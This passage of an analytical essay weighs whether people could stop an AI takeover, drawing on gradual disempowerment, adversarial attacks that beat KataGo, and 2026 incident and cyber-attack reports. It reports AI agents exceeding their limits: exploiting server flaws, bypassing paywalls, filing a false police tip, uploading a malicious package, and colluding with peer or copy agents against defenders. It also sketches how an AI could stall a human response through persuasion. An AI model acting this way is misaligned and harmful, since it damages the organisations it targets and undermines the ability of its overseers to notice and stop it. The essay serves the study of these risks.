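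Her percentage can only be an estimate, because nobody knows how much progress a takeover would require. The July agents were a large advance in scale and cooperation, but they hadn't faced a determined human opponent for long, which is when adaptability would matter most. In Cotra's scenario, though, the agents would avoid most of the fighting, because people would find them useful and give them much of the power they needed.

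### Losing power without a contest

People might also hand over power to AI systems that aren't trying to get it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. A shop sells you coffee because you have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

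If AI did the work better and more cheaply, the money paid for work would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, and might listen to them less. Competition would make this shift hard to stop, because a firm that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Students would have little reason to spend years training for jobs they expected to disappear, so fewer people could do the work if anyone wanted to return to human labour. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more AI.

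Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy is richer than ever.

Whether this counts as a takeover depends on what "against people's wishes" means. People would agree to most of the steps, but hardly anyone would have chosen the result. If they could no longer reverse it, their situation would be much the same as if they had lost a war.

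An AI on this route would not need to outwit anyone. It would get plenty of practice, because employers expect a new system to make mistakes and pay engineers to correct them. In the ten-obstacle example, this is close to having unlimited tries with no danger from failure. No single system would need every human ability either, because thousands of specialised systems could together replace people.

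But gradual disempowerment does require broad ability across all those systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Labour's share of income has also held up through a great deal of earlier mechanisation. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the thinking to people, while AI may take over the thinking too.

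If AI never learned to handle unfamiliar problems, employers would still need people for them, and those people would have some bargaining power. Step 4 supports no more than that here, and that power may not help many of us. If one worker in a hundred dealt with everything the machines couldn't, only that worker could still go on strike.

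## Could human adaptability defeat an AI that tried to take over?

The second version of the argument is that people could stop an AI even if it were very good at unfamiliar problems. People would start with large advantages. There are more than eight billion of them, and they live so differently that no single plan would work on everybody. They have armies, courts and health services that keep working when individual members fail. They also control the physical things that AI depends on. However intelligent an AI is, it can't run without chips, and the chips need electricity and cooling. People run the power stations, own the buildings that house the chips and make the spare parts.

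People also have a good record against some new threats. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on a treaty against the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. When Covid-19 appeared, researchers had working vaccines within a year. But an AI could study the people fighting it and change its behaviour to defeat them, whereas chemicals don't adapt and viruses mutate at random. The best experiments on how people fare against a far more skilled opponent that is trying to win come from the board game Go.

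### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The best Go programs are much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, and beat it.

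Their first attacker got a weaker setting of KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. So they trained another attacker against the repaired version, and it learned a better strategy, which was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

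The new attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes a good home computer over an hour. Yet the attacker had learned only how to beat KataGo, and was bad enough at Go to lose to human amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied records of these games until he could use the trick himself. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against four more leading programs.

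So a person can defeat a far more skilled machine. But the case is better evidence that people can learn a winning strategy than that they can discover one. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had ever exploited the flaw. People thought of building a program to look for flaws, and that program found this one, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training.

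The program also had a copy of KataGo to practise on, which stayed the same from one game to the next, and losing to it had no consequences. People facing a hostile AI could prepare this way only if somebody, perhaps its developer, still had a copy of it, and if they had time to practise before the AI changed.

KataGo's developer started adding positions from the ring trick to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table gives some results from both studies.

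| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on the ring trick | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

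The defences stopped the original attacker almost completely, and KataGo became harder to beat when it examined more positions. But finding a new attack took much less computing power than building the defence. The attacker in the last row needed less than 5 per cent of what had gone into the version it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

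A superhuman machine can therefore have a weakness that its makers know about but cannot fully fix, which is encouraging for anyone who might have to fight one. However, KataGo had no means of analyzing why it kept losing in the same way. In the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra corrected its theories when its predictions failed, so a trick might not work for long on a system like that. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face went days without correcting a false belief.

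### Adapting and still losing

People have sometimes adapted well to an invader and still lost. In 1532, the Inca ruler Atahualpa allowed fewer than 200 Spaniards to march to his camp, apparently because such a small group seemed harmless, and they took him prisoner. His empire had just fought a civil war, and several of its peoples sided with the Spaniards. Within five years, Inca fighters were using captured weapons and horses, and they won the battle of Ollantaytambo, where they flooded the plain so that the Spanish cavalry couldn't charge. But by then the Spaniards held the capital and could bring in reinforcements, and European diseases had killed many of the people who might have resisted. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

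The Spanish defeat of the Incas shows that the ability to improvise isn't enough. It doesn't show that a less adaptable machine would win, because the Spaniards were as adaptable as the Incas. To defend themselves successfully, people must notice the threat, agree on what to do, act in time and still have the means to act. Recent events provide some evidence about each of these conditions.

### Noticing

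Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, for example, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have.

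Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a Claude model submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but detecting and reporting it took two months. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

A takeover attempt would eventually leave far more traces than one web form, so this delay is a poor guide to how long people would take to notice a large attack. But they might be similarly slow to notice the first steps, which could be just as small. OpenAI also didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

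Anthropic had earlier found cases of Claude attacking real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search for such cases covered 481 million records of Claude's work.

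Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done in these incidents. So the search was large even without concealment, whereas an AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to hide the evidence.

### Agreeing

Sometimes one organization can act against an AI without anyone else's agreement, as Hugging Face did when it cut off the agents' access. Agreement becomes necessary when an AI runs in many places under different owners, or when shutting it down would cost a lot of people money.

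Governments can respond quickly to a small incident with a clear cause. Anthropic published its October report on a Friday, after briefing the White House, and by the next day IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) had reported a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. But Anthropic had admitted what happened, and hardly anyone had a reason to dispute it. A government deciding whether to close its country's most profitable data centres would hear from many people with a reason to dispute what had happened.

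A hostile AI could also talk to people and search for their weaknesses, much as the Go attacker searched for KataGo's. One possible weakness is how readily people change their minds in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with highly motivated human experts. The research covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, and it raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did.

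Part of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts did as well. That suggests the AI has no mysterious power over people's minds. But nobody could impose those limits on a hostile AI.

Persuading a stranger to give to charity is easier than persuading a general to surrender. People who knew they were talking to an enemy would be on their guard, or could refuse to talk at all. But an AI wouldn't have to convince most people. If a response needed several governments to act together, keeping one of them undecided for a few weeks might be enough. The AI could argue, with some justification, that the evidence was incomplete and that a shutdown would put hospitals at risk. Its opponents could use AI to make their own case, but delay would usually favor the attacker.

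### Acting in time

The evidence about timing comes mostly from attacks in which people used AI as a tool, so it shows how fast such attacks are but little about what AI systems would do by themselves. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. The attackers connect a cheap AI model to software designed for testing a network's defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that these tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run.

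*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries. At that rate, a single agent working day and night could break into about 960 organisations in the two months that the false police tip took to come to light. This figure illustrates how much an attacker could do before a slow response began, but it is not a forecast, because real targets vary in difficulty.

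The NCSC saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and its officials wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything". In one way this supports the human-defence version of the argument, because people could stop such attacks with existing methods. Most of the weaknesses can still be repaired. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

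But many of the attacks succeeded because organisations hadn't applied fixes that engineers had worked out, in some cases many years earlier. The owner of an old computer system may not know that it is still running, or may not want to pay for a replacement, and ingenuity doesn't help with either problem. To defeat an AI by adapting, people would also have to apply known fixes in thousands of places, and they are often slow to do that.

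A week after the NCSC's statement, a test gave less reason to think known remedies would be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models broke through in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. In April, AISI had reported that a model had for the first time completed a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

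AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer shouldn't be able to repeat the result. The test also used a simulated network, and breaking into one network falls far short of controlling a country. Still, the test is better evidence about a takeover than the autumn attacks are, because an AI capable of attempting one would probably resemble the strongest models more than the cheap ones that criminals use. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

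### Keeping the means

If everything else failed, people could turn off the electricity. This is their greatest advantage, and would probably defeat an AI that ran in one building. It would be less useful against copies in many countries, because people at each site would have to find the copies and be willing to act. Shutting down every large data centre would also shut down the payments, deliveries and medical records that rely on them.

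The defenders might have lost control of the electricity, too. In November, the head of the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Cutting off power wouldn't give an AI control of it, and a blackout would harm an AI that needed the same grid. But a blackout could disrupt the communications people use to organise a defence, while an AI in a data centre with its own generators kept running.

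People can lose the means to resist an AI by coming to depend on it, even if it never attacks them. A hospital might use one AI system to schedule operations, order drugs and keep records. In the first year, the staff could go back to paper if the system misbehaved. Ten years later, the people who knew the paper system have retired, and the hospital treats twice as many patients with the same number of clerks. The staff can still switch the system off, but doing so would now endanger lives, so the managers will want to be very sure it is necessary. This is gradual disempowerment on a small scale, and it makes all the other conditions harder to meet. When a false alarm could kill patients, people will demand more evidence, argue for longer and act later.

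### Help from other AI systems

People could also use AI to defend themselves. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders can use it to strengthen their systems and detect threats. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, who says AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity head at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. Organisations that survive may end up with safer systems.

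For now, the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. Its paper *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One obvious difference is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose program crashes can try again, but a bank whose automated defender shuts down the wrong computer suffers the kind of disruption an attacker might have caused. Even careful repairs can cause problems. Johnson mentions US outages that seem to have come partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

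The more of the noticing, deciding and acting an AI does in a defence of this kind, the less the defence's success is evidence of human adaptability. People usually get the credit for what they do with tools, as a navy does when it finds a submarine with sonar. The Go case is similar, since a program discovered the trick but Pelrine understood it and could use it without the program. However, a security team that installs its AI's repairs without understanding them would have learned little that it could use if the AI stopped working or worked for the other side.

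Relying on AI for defense also conflicts with the first version of the argument, which depends on machines being unable to handle unfamiliar problems. If the defenders' systems can handle a hostile AI's unfamiliar attacks, step 2 is false, and the attacker's systems can presumably handle unfamiliar problems too.

Even good AI helpers may share the same flaw. People used the ring trick to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, though different teams had built these programs. If thousands of companies relied on a few similar models for defence, an attacker that found a flaw in one might get past many of them. The helpers would also have to stay loyal to the people they were defending. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in partly to help their peers, and a model guarding a network might likewise help a copy of itself that was attacking the network.

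Defenders still need such help, since people working unaided would be too slow against attacks like the one in Argentina. But they also have reason to keep some staff who can run a network, a hospital or a power station without AI, and to let them practise. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so competitors that don't do it will have lower costs.
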